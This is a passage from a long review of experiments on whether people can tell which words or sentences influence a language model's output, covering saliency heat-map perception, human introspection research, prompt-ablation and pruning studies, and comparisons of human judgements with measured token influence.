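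In one study, 50 people saw 150 sentences from online reviews and were told that a model was judging the sentiment. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to the model. The words were coloured at random, so the colours had no connection with a word's length or meaning. If ratings still depended on length or meaning, the readers were adding information that the colours did not contain.

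Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the experiment's 7,500 ratings. The model gives each factor its own curve and allows for some people rating higher than others. Colour had by far the largest effect, moving the model's underlying rating scale by roughly ten units. Word length moved it by less than one unit, but the effect was statistically significant. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words had a larger coloured area, and then fell. Ratings also drifted upwards during the session and were lower in longer sentences.

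Readers' own opinions also affected the ratings. They rated words with strongly positive or negative meanings higher than the colours justified. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would matter. Schuff and colleagues think that people partly judged what would matter to themselves, which is easier than judging what mattered to the model. The colours in this experiment did not describe a real model, but with an accurate heat map the same habit would lead people to discount the words whose importance would surprise them.

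A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, also found effects of word length, sentence length and time. Capital letters raised ratings too, by 1.91 units for words entirely in capitals and 0.41 for words with a capital first letter. The estimate for words entirely in capitals is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.96. A third study, with 60 participants and scores from a real attribution method, again found an effect of word length.

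The third study also tried bar charts instead of colours. Every word's bar had the same drawing area, and the effect of word length disappeared. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors removed the drift over time but created a new distortion related to word length. Neither display removed most of the other effects.

The colour of neighbouring words can also affect a word's rating. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about 150 Wikipedia sentences to test, for example, whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. Of their 100 participants, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw scores from SHAP, a common attribution method.

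With random colours, a neighbouring word's colour affected how people rated a word. When two words formed a phrase, a darker left-hand word tended to raise the rating of the word after it, provided that word's own colour was neither very light nor very dark. When the neighbours didn't form a phrase, a darker neighbour tended to lower the rating. These effects were small compared with the effect of the word's own colour, and two of the three significant results only just passed the 5% level (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049). With SHAP scores, the phrase effect came from the right-hand neighbour and could go in either direction. The experiments are good evidence that neighbours can affect ratings, but they don't support a general rule for correcting them.

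### Whether people know their own reasons

Even when people judge a text's effect on themselves, they may not know which words affected them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in effect ran a removal test on human readers. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read the whole scene, while others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either.

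The students rated the scene's emotional impact on a seven-point scale, and removing either passage changed the average by less than 0.1. Yet 86% of those who read the description of the crib said it increased the impact. Students who read the shortened versions predicted that the missing passages would have much the same effects as the other students reported.

People can also miss a real influence. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the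 pairs had probably had an effect.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked for their reasons, they judge which causes seem plausible instead of remembering how they reached their answer. Their reports are therefore right when the real cause also seems plausible. On this account, readers of the film review would probably name "superb" as a reason for their verdict whether or not it had affected them, and would seldom name "but".

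Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, so their examples don't show how often such reports are wrong. They also acknowledge that some students may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear, and that the studies don't prove people can never report accurately.

More recent evidence is more favourable to self-report. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights.

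The average correlation for individual participants was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies on homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies on homes had predicted 0.44. About half the participants in those studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. These results are better than usual, since correlations between weights measured in different ways typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

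Morris and colleagues show that Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism doesn't apply to every kind of judgement. But their participants had a list of nine named attributes, made 100 similar choices and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Someone highlighting a sentence is reporting on one quick reading, in which words like "but" may play a part without being noticed. People will therefore probably report the role of "superb" more accurately than that of "but", though these experiments did not test individual words.

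Tan applies the earlier psychology to datasets of human explanations. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. Similarly, an annotator may label a text correctly without being able to say how. Tan also notes that people readily explain wrong labels, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Some of these explanations aren't self-reports. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that the people who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI had not chosen the labels.

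People who judge which words influence a model can't see its internal process, so they are outside observers. Morris and colleagues also tested outside observers, showing each one all 100 choices made by another participant and paying a bonus for accurate estimates of that person's weights. The average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. An annotator who reads a single prompt has much less evidence than those observers had, and usually hasn't seen how the model responds when any of the words change.

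## Words that seem critical but change little

Nisbett and Wilson's students thought the description of a messy crib made a scene more moving, but removing it barely changed how readers rated the scene. Since at least 2021, researchers have run similar tests on language models by deleting instructions that look essential or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or instructions for the wrong task. The models have often done about as well as before.

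Few of these researchers asked anyone which words looked essential. Most either assumed that people would consider a piece of text critical or relied on common advice about writing prompts. Most of the experiments therefore provide evidence about models, but little about how often people misjudge them.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for the sentence pairs. Instructive templates contained the right question, while misleading ones contained a different question, such as whether the first sentence was sports news. Irrelevant templates included a remark on another subject, such as how long to boil bonito flakes, and null templates added nothing.

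In most of the experiments, the models also learned from between 4 and 256 solved examples. They learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, and this was true even of GPT-3, the largest model tested. They did far worse with null templates. Results with misleading templates varied with the model and with how far the template's question was from the real task.

Solved examples can show a model what to do whatever the template says, so the template's effect is clearer without them. Without examples, T0++, a model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, got 78% of the pairs right with a template containing "Are we justified in saying" before the second sentence, and also 78% with one containing "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. But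 these are two selected templates. Across whole categories, T0++ did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind.

The words the models had to use as answers mattered much more. Normally "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first and "no" that it didn't. When Webson and Pavlick swapped them for ALBERT, a small model, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 percentage points lower. A version of T0 also learned much faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick expected people to do the opposite.

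They did not test any people, though. They found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ did, when the only text between the two sentences was a complaint about inflections in English.

### The same instructions given to people

Two years later, the same two researchers and two colleagues ran the experiment on people (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*). They collected 597 responses on Mechanical Turk and discarded 93 from people who had finished implausibly fast. Each person saw the test item first, so nobody could work out the task from earlier items.

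The sentence pairs for the misleading templates were chosen so that the two tasks had opposite answers. In one pair, the first text explained that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second called a female rabbit a buck. The template asked whether the two texts had many similar words. Someone answering that question would say yes, while someone checking whether the second text followed from the first would say no.

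People coped well with irrelevant instructions. When the instruction was the complaint about inflections, they got 79% of the pairs right, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. Webson and colleagues had picked easy pairs, so the 79% is not directly comparable with the 72% from the earlier study, but it clearly isn't hard to find people who succeed with that prompt.

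People responded to misleading instructions differently from most of the models. When a template asked whether the second sentence had the same meaning as the first, people answered that question and scored zero on the inference task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, which means they ignored the question, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Each misleading template had only five sentence pairs, so 60% is three pairs. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, although its results varied widely between templates.

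Webson and colleagues therefore no longer take a model's success with irrelevant instructions as a sign that it handles instructions differently from people, since people also do well with them. They still regard models' failure to follow misleading instructions as a concern.

Even that difference may shrink when people get feedback. In a small pilot, undergraduates answered 32 items under one instruction, and some learned after each answer whether it was right for the inference task. One student whose instruction was about paraphrasing worked out the real task from the feedback and switched to it. In the 2021 study, the models that learned from solved examples had a similar chance to discover the real task.

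Webson and colleagues acknowledge that inference may be an unusually natural default. A prompt with two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" suggests few other tasks. Replacing an instruction with an irrelevant sentence does more harm when the instruction would have changed how the model works on the problem. In the experiment by Kojima and colleagues, "It's a beautiful day" worked much worse than "Let's think step by step" on arithmetic problems.

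The study also measured what people did, not what they would have rated as important. A person could rate the instruction as the most important part of the prompt and still do the task well without it.

The newest model in these two studies is the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Developers have since put much more effort into training models to follow instructions, so a current model asked about grammar would probably answer about grammar. The old scores for misleading prompts are therefore not a good guide to current models.

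### Which parts of a task definition can go

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) used a collection of several hundred language tasks, each with a written definition of a few sentences. Three of the researchers sorted the text of each definition into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input, descriptions of the output and lists of permitted labels. They then removed one kind at a time from all the definitions, retrained the models and tested them on tasks not used in training.

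The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much a model's output overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. T5-Large has 770 million parameters and T5-XL has 3 billion.

| Definition | Tokens kept | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Without additional details | 56% | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 67% | 50.0 | 51.6 |
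| Without information about labels | 80% | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| All the words in random order | 100% | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| No definition | 0% | 43.6 | 44.3 |

Removing the information about labels, a fifth of the text, lowered performance as much as removing the whole definition. Removing the additional details, which made up 44% of the text, had little effect. T5-XL scored 53.2 when given only the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels, almost the same as with the complete definition.

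Yin and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the input are unnecessary, but this conclusion fits T5-Large better than T5-XL. Without these descriptions, T5-XL lost 5.9 points on classification tasks, where the model chooses from fixed labels, and gained 0.8 on tasks where it writes free text. Averaging over both kinds of task hides most of the loss. Removing the additional details also hurt T5-XL more than T5-Large. If that trend continues, the details of an instruction matter more to today's much larger models than these results suggest.

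Removing the list of labels from the prompt had almost no effect on classification tasks whose labels had appeared in training, but it lowered performance by 15.9 points on tasks with new labels. No reader could tell from the prompt which labels had appeared in training.

Because Yin and colleagues retrained the models after each removal, the scores measure how well a model can learn to do the tasks without a given kind of content. A model trained with descriptions of the input might do worse if they were removed without retraining. Every prompt also included two solved examples. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), which describes a similar experiment, cites earlier evidence that both people and models can guess a task from a few examples. Some of the definitions may have repeated what the examples showed.

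In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues avoided the retraining by training the models on complete definitions and then automatically shortening the definitions of new tasks. Their algorithm deleted each phrase in turn, starting with the longest, and restored it if the model's score on 100 examples fell. They tested the shortened definitions on 100 other examples per task. T5-XL's average score rose from 50.3 to 53.1 with 41% of the tokens left.

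The shortened definitions kept 80% of the explanations of labels but only about a third of the main descriptions of the input. In some cases the procedure removed even the main verb, which tells the model what to do, and the model did better without it. Most readers would probably call that verb essential, but the researchers labelled each passage by its content and did not ask anyone to judge its importance.

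### Politeness, urgency and the order of labels

People who write prompts often add words that carry no information about the task, such as "please" or a request to be careful. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested several of these additions, along with many other changes, in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* Five open models labelled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony or emotion, giving 100 answers for each text and prompt. Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the labels under each changed prompt with those under the original. Some of their values are above 0.69, so their scale must differ from that of the formula given earlier, and the values can safely be compared only with others from the same study.

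"Please" made almost no difference. The original prompt asked "How do you rate" the text, and two variants turned this into a command, one with "please" and one without. For all 20 combinations of model and task, the two commands' distances from the original were within 0.02 of each other. The commands could still differ from the original in different ways, but if "please" had a large effect, the distances would be unlikely to be so close every time.

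"Be careful with your answer" also did little. For every model and task, it moved the labels less than the average of the changes that Li and colleagues had classed as neutral, such as synonyms, typing errors and punctuation. Reversing the order of the labels, also classed as neutral, could have a large effect. On the politeness task, it moved Mixtral-8x7B's labels by 0.60, while "Be careful" moved them by 0.10. The largest shifts came from changing the labels themselves.

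These results cover "please" and short appeals to the model, and they fit those of Cai and colleagues, who found only small average effects of tone. Offering the model a tip, threatening it or telling it to act as an expert adds more content to a prompt, and could have a different effect.

Li and colleagues had assumed that people would react little to the neutral changes, and they checked this for two of the tasks. Ten annotators labelled each text under each of ten prompts. The average distance from the original prompt was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, but most of the human figure is probably chance, because ten answers give a much rougher picture of a distribution than 100 do. Even changing only a conjunction gave distances of 0.31 and 0.32 for people, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the models.

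Significance tests are a better guide. When the prompt offered different labels, both people's and models' answers changed significantly. In Li and colleagues' tests, misspelt labels affected people in the emotion task and reversed labels affected them in the offensiveness task, although the paper concludes that people are more resilient than models to typing errors and reversed labels. "Be careful" also had a significant effect on people in the emotion task, but only at the 5% level and in one of 18 comparisons, so it could be chance.

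Other changes in wording can have large effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares five versions of one labelling prompt, all intended to mean the same thing. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by 3.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and a version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8.4 to 28.1 points. Someone reading the prompts for meaning would have no reason to expect such gaps.

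### Averages and single questions

Most of these experiments report averages, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. T0++ scored 78% with both the question about justification and the one about grammar, so it got 22% of the pairs wrong each time. Switching templates could have changed anywhere from none of its answers, if it got the same pairs wrong both times, to 44% of them, if the two sets of errors didn't overlap.

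When Jiang and colleagues blanked out single words, many of the changed answers cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The small average effects of politeness could also hide gains on some questions and losses on others.

A phrase's average effect is a reasonable guide for someone choosing a prompt for thousands of questions, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the phrase affected one particular answer, such as a loan decision. To find that out, an experimenter has to run the model on that prompt several times with the phrase and several times without it.

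### How much of a prompt can go

How much text one can delete without harm depends heavily on the task. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) used attribution methods to score the tokens of a text, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones to make prompts cheaper. As a check, they also tried deleting random tokens and deleting the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after each kind of deletion, with tokens scored by one of the two attribution methods.

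| Tokens deleted | Film reviews | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| The lowest-scoring fifth | 95.6% | 72.4% |
| A random fifth | 95.1% | 37.3% |
| The highest-scoring fifth | 91.4% | 4.0% |

The model still classified more than nine in ten reviews correctly as positive or negative without the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens, which should include many of the words of praise and blame. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the reviews and their labels in training. The rest of a review may also usually be enough to show whether it is positive or negative. An arithmetic problem, by contrast, often states each number only once, and nobody can solve it without that number.

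The scores came from small separate models, so they do not measure what influenced o3-mini. But the steady decline down the arithmetic column shows that the scores identified tokens that mattered for that task.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a stricter test. They had Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, continue Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Then they deleted tokens from each passage one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the continuation stayed exactly the same, until no further deletion was possible.

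On average, 61% of the tokens could be removed. Most of these were common function words and punctuation, but some carried meaning. One passage described an appeal to "the Government for additional funding, a third", which the model continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". The model's continuation still mentioned the Treasury when the words "the Government for" were removed.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also pruned machine-generated prompts. A search algorithm had tried out tokens until it found a string of ten that made the model produce a chosen continuation. These strings look like nonsense to a reader. About 73% of them could lose at least one token, and the average loss was 2.6 tokens out of ten. Much more could be removed from natural text, perhaps because it was about four times as long and wasn't written to trigger a particular continuation.

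The 61% figure is easy to overinterpret. The continuations averaged only eight tokens, and a deletion passed the test if each of those tokens remained the most likely one, even if the continuation became much less probable. When several deletions were possible, the procedure chose one at random, so another run might have kept words that this one removed. The sample may also favour continuations that are easy to trigger, because it includes only those for which the search had found a machine-generated prompt. The results were similar for five other models, none with more than 12 billion parameters. In the only one trained as a chat model, about 54% of the natural text could be deleted.

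### Where the influence gathers

If so much of a prompt can be removed, the remaining tokens must have most of the influence. Melamed and colleagues ranked the tokens of each prompt by their leave-one-out influence and found that the first-ranked token usually had far more influence than the others, in both natural and machine-generated prompts. In models without chat training, the first-ranked token in machine-generated prompts was most often a punctuation mark. Nouns were the largest group at the other ranks.

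The full stop had by far the highest score in "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed.", as in the earlier sentence about Tom, at 17.82 compared with 1.07 for "Bob" and 0.94 for "picture".

In their pruning experiments, Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that deleting the last token of a prompt almost always changed the continuation, and replacing it nearly always changed the continuation drastically. Earlier tokens were easier to replace. In the machine-generated prompts, deleting any of the tokens that had survived pruning changed the output, but about three-quarters of them could be replaced by at least one other common token without changing it. Some had hundreds of substitutes with unrelated meanings.

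This concentration comes partly from the kind of text tested, because the prompts were passages for the model to continue. Chat software normally adds fixed markers after the user's last word, which may reduce the influence of the user's own punctuation. Without the full stop, no word dominates the sentence about Bob, where "Bob" and "picture" score nearly the same. In the sentence about Tom, "Tom" still scores more than three times as much as "played". The share of influence held by a few meaningful words therefore varies between sentences, so a reader would have to judge each prompt separately.

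## Tests of whether people can pick out influential text

Four experiments have compared people's judgements with measurements made on the same text. People did fairly well in two and badly in two. The experiments used different participants, questions and kinds of text, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Choosing the important words of a prompt

Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave 15 people seven short instructions, including "Let's think step-by-step", and asked them to choose up to three words from each that were most helpful for solving a task.

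The researchers measured agreement between participants using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that two people both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people choose three words each and have two in common, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The average was 0.47.

How good that agreement is depends on the length of the prompt, because people agree more by chance on short prompts. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" has ten words when split at the spaces, and two people who each chose three at random would average 0.20. "Let's think step-by-step" has only three words, and two people who each chose two at random would average 0.56. The other six prompts all have at least eight words, so the participants probably agreed more than chance would explain. But people who only avoided words like "a" and "the" would also agree more than chance.

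For "Let's think step-by-step", the researchers then compared the participants with four models. They calculated how often participants chose each word and, for each model, the share of tasks in which editing the word had a significant effect. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 matched the participants closely, while Mixtral and especially Llama 2 matched them less well. "Step-by-step" was highly important for the participants and all four models, and "Let's" was consistently less important.

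For this prompt, the match is based on three words per model, and a random ranking of three words would get the whole order right one time in six. The researchers tested the prompt on three sets of problems, so a model's figure for a word can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The human and model figures also measure different things, so 60% of people choosing a word does not imply that it should affect a model on 60% of tasks.

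Llama 2's weaker match may also be weak evidence of how well people understand it. On BIG-bench, a set of common-sense reasoning tasks, each GPT model had one significant word, while Mixtral and Llama 2 had two or three. When nearly every word in a prompt is significant, people who choose only some of them can't match the model closely. The GPT models may have matched better only because they depended mainly on one word, which was also the most conspicuous.

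Longer prompts are harder to judge. One of the seven prompts told the model to work the problem out "in a step-by-step way" to be sure it had "the right answer". For GPT-4o mini, the three highest-scoring words were "answer", "sure" and "right" on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, and "answer", "step-by-step" and "way" on GSM8K. A reader who expected "step-by-step" to matter most would have been wrong about AQUA-RAT, although the scores were so close that the order of the words may be due to chance.

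The survey also asked participants for the most helpful word, but a word can have a large influence without being helpful. In the prompt about taking a deep breath, "step-by-step" had the highest score on both AQUA-RAT and GSM8K, yet the researchers describe a case in which removing it made GPT-4o mini more accurate. In that case, a participant who chose "step-by-step" would have identified an influential word while wrongly believing that it helped.

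People can judge well which word in a prompt is influential when the model only has to repeat a word. To check their score for word influence before the main experiment, Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 20 simple prompts, such as "Say the word green", and decided in advance which word determined the right output. The score ranked that word highest in 18 of the 20 prompts for GPT-4o mini and in all 20 for GPT-3.5.

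### Which sentence changes a later one?

In a larger experiment, researchers asked 80 people directly about influence on a model. The questions were about sentences from the reasoning that models write before they answer, not words from a prompt.

The experimenters had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve problems from GSM8K. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning and had it write a later sentence again. Another model then rated from 1 to 10 how similar the new sentence was to the old one. If the two were very different, the removed sentence had influenced the later one. The models always chose the most likely token and ran on the same hardware, so only the removal could have caused a difference.

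Each of the 50 questions showed a problem and the model's reasoning up to a highlighted target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked A to D. Participants had to find the only one whose removal would have made the model write a significantly different target sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would have started without it.

One question used a problem about sheep. Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target sentence was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." The options were:

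- A: "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle."
- B: "First, let me note down the information given."
- C: "Seattle has 20 sheep."
- D: "That's straightforward."

The right answer was C, but at least half the participants chose A. Without C, the model started a sentence about working out how many sheep Charleston has in order to find how many Toulouse has. A was wrong because the model had repeated the relation between the two cities just before the target sentence, so the relation was still in the text without A. A was still a sensible choice, since the target sentence needs both that relation and the number 20. The participants could have worked out the answer if they had noticed the repetition.

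Another question would have been much harder to work out. The problem was about the price of 16 glasses, and the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" Most participants who agreed on an answer chose a sentence that calculated the discounted price. The right answer was the first sentence of the reasoning, "Okay, let's see," though nothing in its meaning suggests that it would lead to a doubt more than a dozen sentences later. Without it, the model stated the total cost instead of questioning its work.

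Participants got 29.0% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often or had seen such reasoning before. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer didn't help.

Combining the participants' answers helped a little. The most popular answer was right on 20 of the 50 questions (40%), a score that guessing would reach less than 2% of the time, so the group's choices probably contained some information about the models. Agreement did not indicate accuracy, since the most popular answer was also right on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose it. The study's abstract gives 42% for questions with high agreement, but the detailed results give 40%.

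People's accuracy was 37.8% on questions about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on questions about Qwen3-32B. The second figure is below chance, so the wrong options must have looked more convincing than the right one on many of the Qwen questions. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for part of the difference.

The experimenters chose questions to balance the two models, the problems and the position of the right answer, and did not look for questions that would fool people. The results are therefore better evidence of how often people go wrong, at least on this kind of question, than a collection of surprising examples would be.

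The balancing also removed distance as a useful clue. If nearby sentences usually have more influence than distant ones, a person could do well by always choosing the nearest. In this test, that strategy would score only about 25%, because the right answer was in each of the four positions about equally often.

Some answers may also have been marked wrong because of how the experiment measured influence. As in the example of the deleted "and", removing "Okay, let's see" may have shifted the probabilities only slightly, but enough to change which of two nearly tied continuations the model produced. A participant who thought the sentence hardly mattered would then have been marked wrong despite being right about the probabilities.

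It is also unclear how well the result carries over to prompts. Removing a sentence takes away more information than removing a word, but reasoning often repeats information from the original problem. The model always had access to that problem, so it could recover many of the missing facts, whereas a prompt may state a fact only once.

### Recognising the words that matter in nonsense

The best evidence that people can find influential text comes from prompts that look like nonsense. Rakotonirina and colleagues used a search algorithm to find short strings that make Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. The four researchers then labelled 1,971 tokens from these prompts themselves. For each token, they looked at the prompt and its continuation and marked whether the token seemed important for producing that continuation.

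The researchers compared the labels with a replacement test. For each token, they tried 10,000 common tokens in its place and counted how many left the continuation exactly the same. A count of only a few means the continuation depends on something quite specific in that position, while a count in the hundreds means the choice of token matters much less.

| Kind of token | Median substitutes if labelled important | Median substitutes if labelled unimportant |
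|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 2 | 35 |
| Words and parts of words | 2 | 23 |
| Digits, punctuation, code and similar | 13.5 | 83 |

The paper's text gives 15 as the median for unimportant tokens, but its detailed results show that 15 is the median for all tokens together.

Words generally had fewer substitutes than symbols, so the annotators could have produced a difference in the first row just by marking words as important and symbols as unimportant. But the difference also appears in the separate rows for words and symbols, so they must have recognised more than whether an item was a word or a symbol.

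They also agreed with each other fairly well. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four gave the same label 63.3% of the time, and at least three did so 89.8% of the time. The average numbers of substitutes suggest that the annotators labelled about a third of the tokens important. If each had chosen that third at random, all four would have agreed only about 21% of the time.

Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that human experts can reliably identify the most influential tokens. The medians differ clearly between the two groups, but they don't measure how often individual labels were right. Tokens labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes but an average of 163, so some must have been very easy to replace.

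The annotators could see the output, which made their task much easier than predicting the continuation from the prompt alone. For example, one prompt contained "Greece" and "Catholics", and the model continued it with "from the Greek Orthodox Church". An annotator labelled "Greece" important, which is easy to do after reading "Greek". The last token probably helped too, since it was nearly impossible to replace and often fitted naturally with the start of the continuation.

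The replacement test also differs from deletion, because the model may need a token in some position even if hundreds of tokens would work there. The annotators were good at recognising which tokens had to be specific, but this doesn't show that they could tell which tokens could be deleted.

These annotators are in a similar position to an auditor trying to explain an answer a model has already given, but not to someone writing a prompt, who has no output to look at yet.

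### Influential words that look irrelevant

People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a word that does affect the model. Jiang and colleagues looked for this mistake mainly in the models' own judgements. They asked each model whether deleting a word would change its top prediction for the next word, using only words whose deletion had changed it, so the correct answer was always yes.

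The two Qwen models answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of these words, depending on the model and the set of questions. The two Gemma models did so for 10.7% to 46.4%. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

The researchers also tested prompt words that had substantially changed the probability of a complete response. The models dismissed between 9.1% and 68.0% of these words. Across all four models and three sets of questions, they dismissed 627 of 1,998 words, or 31%.

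In most cases the models dismissed a smaller share of words when the researchers counted only the more influential ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen-3.5-4B dismissed 68.0% of the words above the lowest cut-off of 0.1 nats per token and 29.4% of those above 0.5. The clearest exception was Qwen-3.5-9B on GSM8K, where the share rose from 38.5% to 44.2%.

When the models judged complete responses, they received the advice that common words are almost always filler. This probably led them to dismiss more words, but it can't explain the high dismissal rates for the next word, because they didn't receive the advice in that test.

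Jiang and colleagues tested whether people would also dismiss the 150 words described earlier, all of which Qwen-3.5-4B had wrongly classified as making no difference. The annotators judged 130 of them, or 87%, superfluous to the reasoning step. The figure was 84% for GSM8K, 90% for TruthfulQA and 86% for MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. With 150 words, sampling error alone could move the overall figure by five or six percentage points in either direction.

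The design is a bigger problem than the sampling error. Three co-authors gave one label per word, and they judged each word's importance to the reasoning rather than its effect on the output. The word "and" can be unnecessary to an argument and still affect how the next sentence is worded.

The experiment also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the annotators could tell influential words from the rest. Suppose they had also judged another 150 words whose deletion changed nothing. If they had called 87% of those superfluous too, their judgements would not have separated the two groups at all, whereas 99% would have meant they recognised some of the difference.

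Qwen-3.5-4B dismissed at least 31.3% of the words that had changed its top prediction. If people would call 87% of those dismissed words superfluous, then as a rough minimum, 27% of all the words that changed the prediction look superfluous to a reader. The true share could be much higher, because people might also dismiss words that the model did not. Even the minimum shows that cases like the "and" example are not rare, provided that other readers would judge the words as the co-authors did.

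In a separate check on GSM8K, human annotators, again drawn from the paper's authors, answered the same question as the models. Cohen's kappa between their answers and each model's answers about its own predictions was between 0.57 and 0.65. The annotators agreed about as well with GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, two outside models that judged the same words.

Deleting each of these words had changed a prediction, so when a person and a model agreed that a word made no difference, both were wrong about that prediction. The agreement suggests that people and models have similar ideas of which words look important. It is not evidence that those ideas are correct, although Jiang and colleagues take it as support for the models' judgements. The paper gives only the level of agreement, so readers can't work out how often the human annotators were wrong.

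These results also match the survey by Gohari Sadr and colleagues less closely than one might expect. There, nouns made up between 47.4% and 65.9% of the significant words, depending on the model, which should help readers who look for words with a clear meaning. Jiang and colleagues found mostly small words such as connectives, partly because their list included only words that a model had rated unimportant, and models rarely give that rating to a number or an important noun.

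### The four comparisons side by side

| Experiment | Who judged | What they judged | Unit of text | Measure of influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gohari Sadr and colleagues | 15 people | Which words were most helpful for a task | Word in a prompt | Whether editing the word changed answers more than repeating the prompt did | Close match for GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5, weaker for Llama 2 |
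| Test on models' reasoning | 80 people | Which sentence would change a later one if it were missing | Sentence in a model's reasoning | Whether removing the sentence changed the later one | 29% right, against 25% by chance |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Four of the paper's authors | Whether a token was important for a continuation they had seen | Token in a machine-generated prompt | How many substitutes left the continuation unchanged | Median of 2 substitutes for important tokens and 35 for others |
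| Jiang and colleagues | Three of the paper's authors | Whether a word was superfluous to the reasoning | Word in a model's reasoning | Whether deleting the word changed the top prediction | 87% of 150 influential words judged superfluous |

None of the four studies asked ordinary readers which words of a normal prompt would change a model's output. The survey used normal prompts but asked what was helpful. The test on models' reasoning asked about the output, but its participants chose between sentences rather than words. The other two relied on a few researchers who knew the subject well, and neither used normal prompts.

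People seem to do better when a word influences the model through its meaning. The link between "Greece" and "Greek" is easy to see, and so is the role of "green" in "Say the word green". Such links are also easy to see in some questions about models' reasoning. In a problem about a dance class, the target sentence was "Let me calculate 25% of 16." Most participants correctly chose the sentence in which the model worked out that 16 students remained. They had little chance of finding "Okay, let's see", because its effect had no visible connection with its meaning.

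This would explain why the results vary so much, but the experiments weren't designed to test it. A proper test would need many influential words of both kinds, mixed with words that have no influence, and readers who didn't know which were which.

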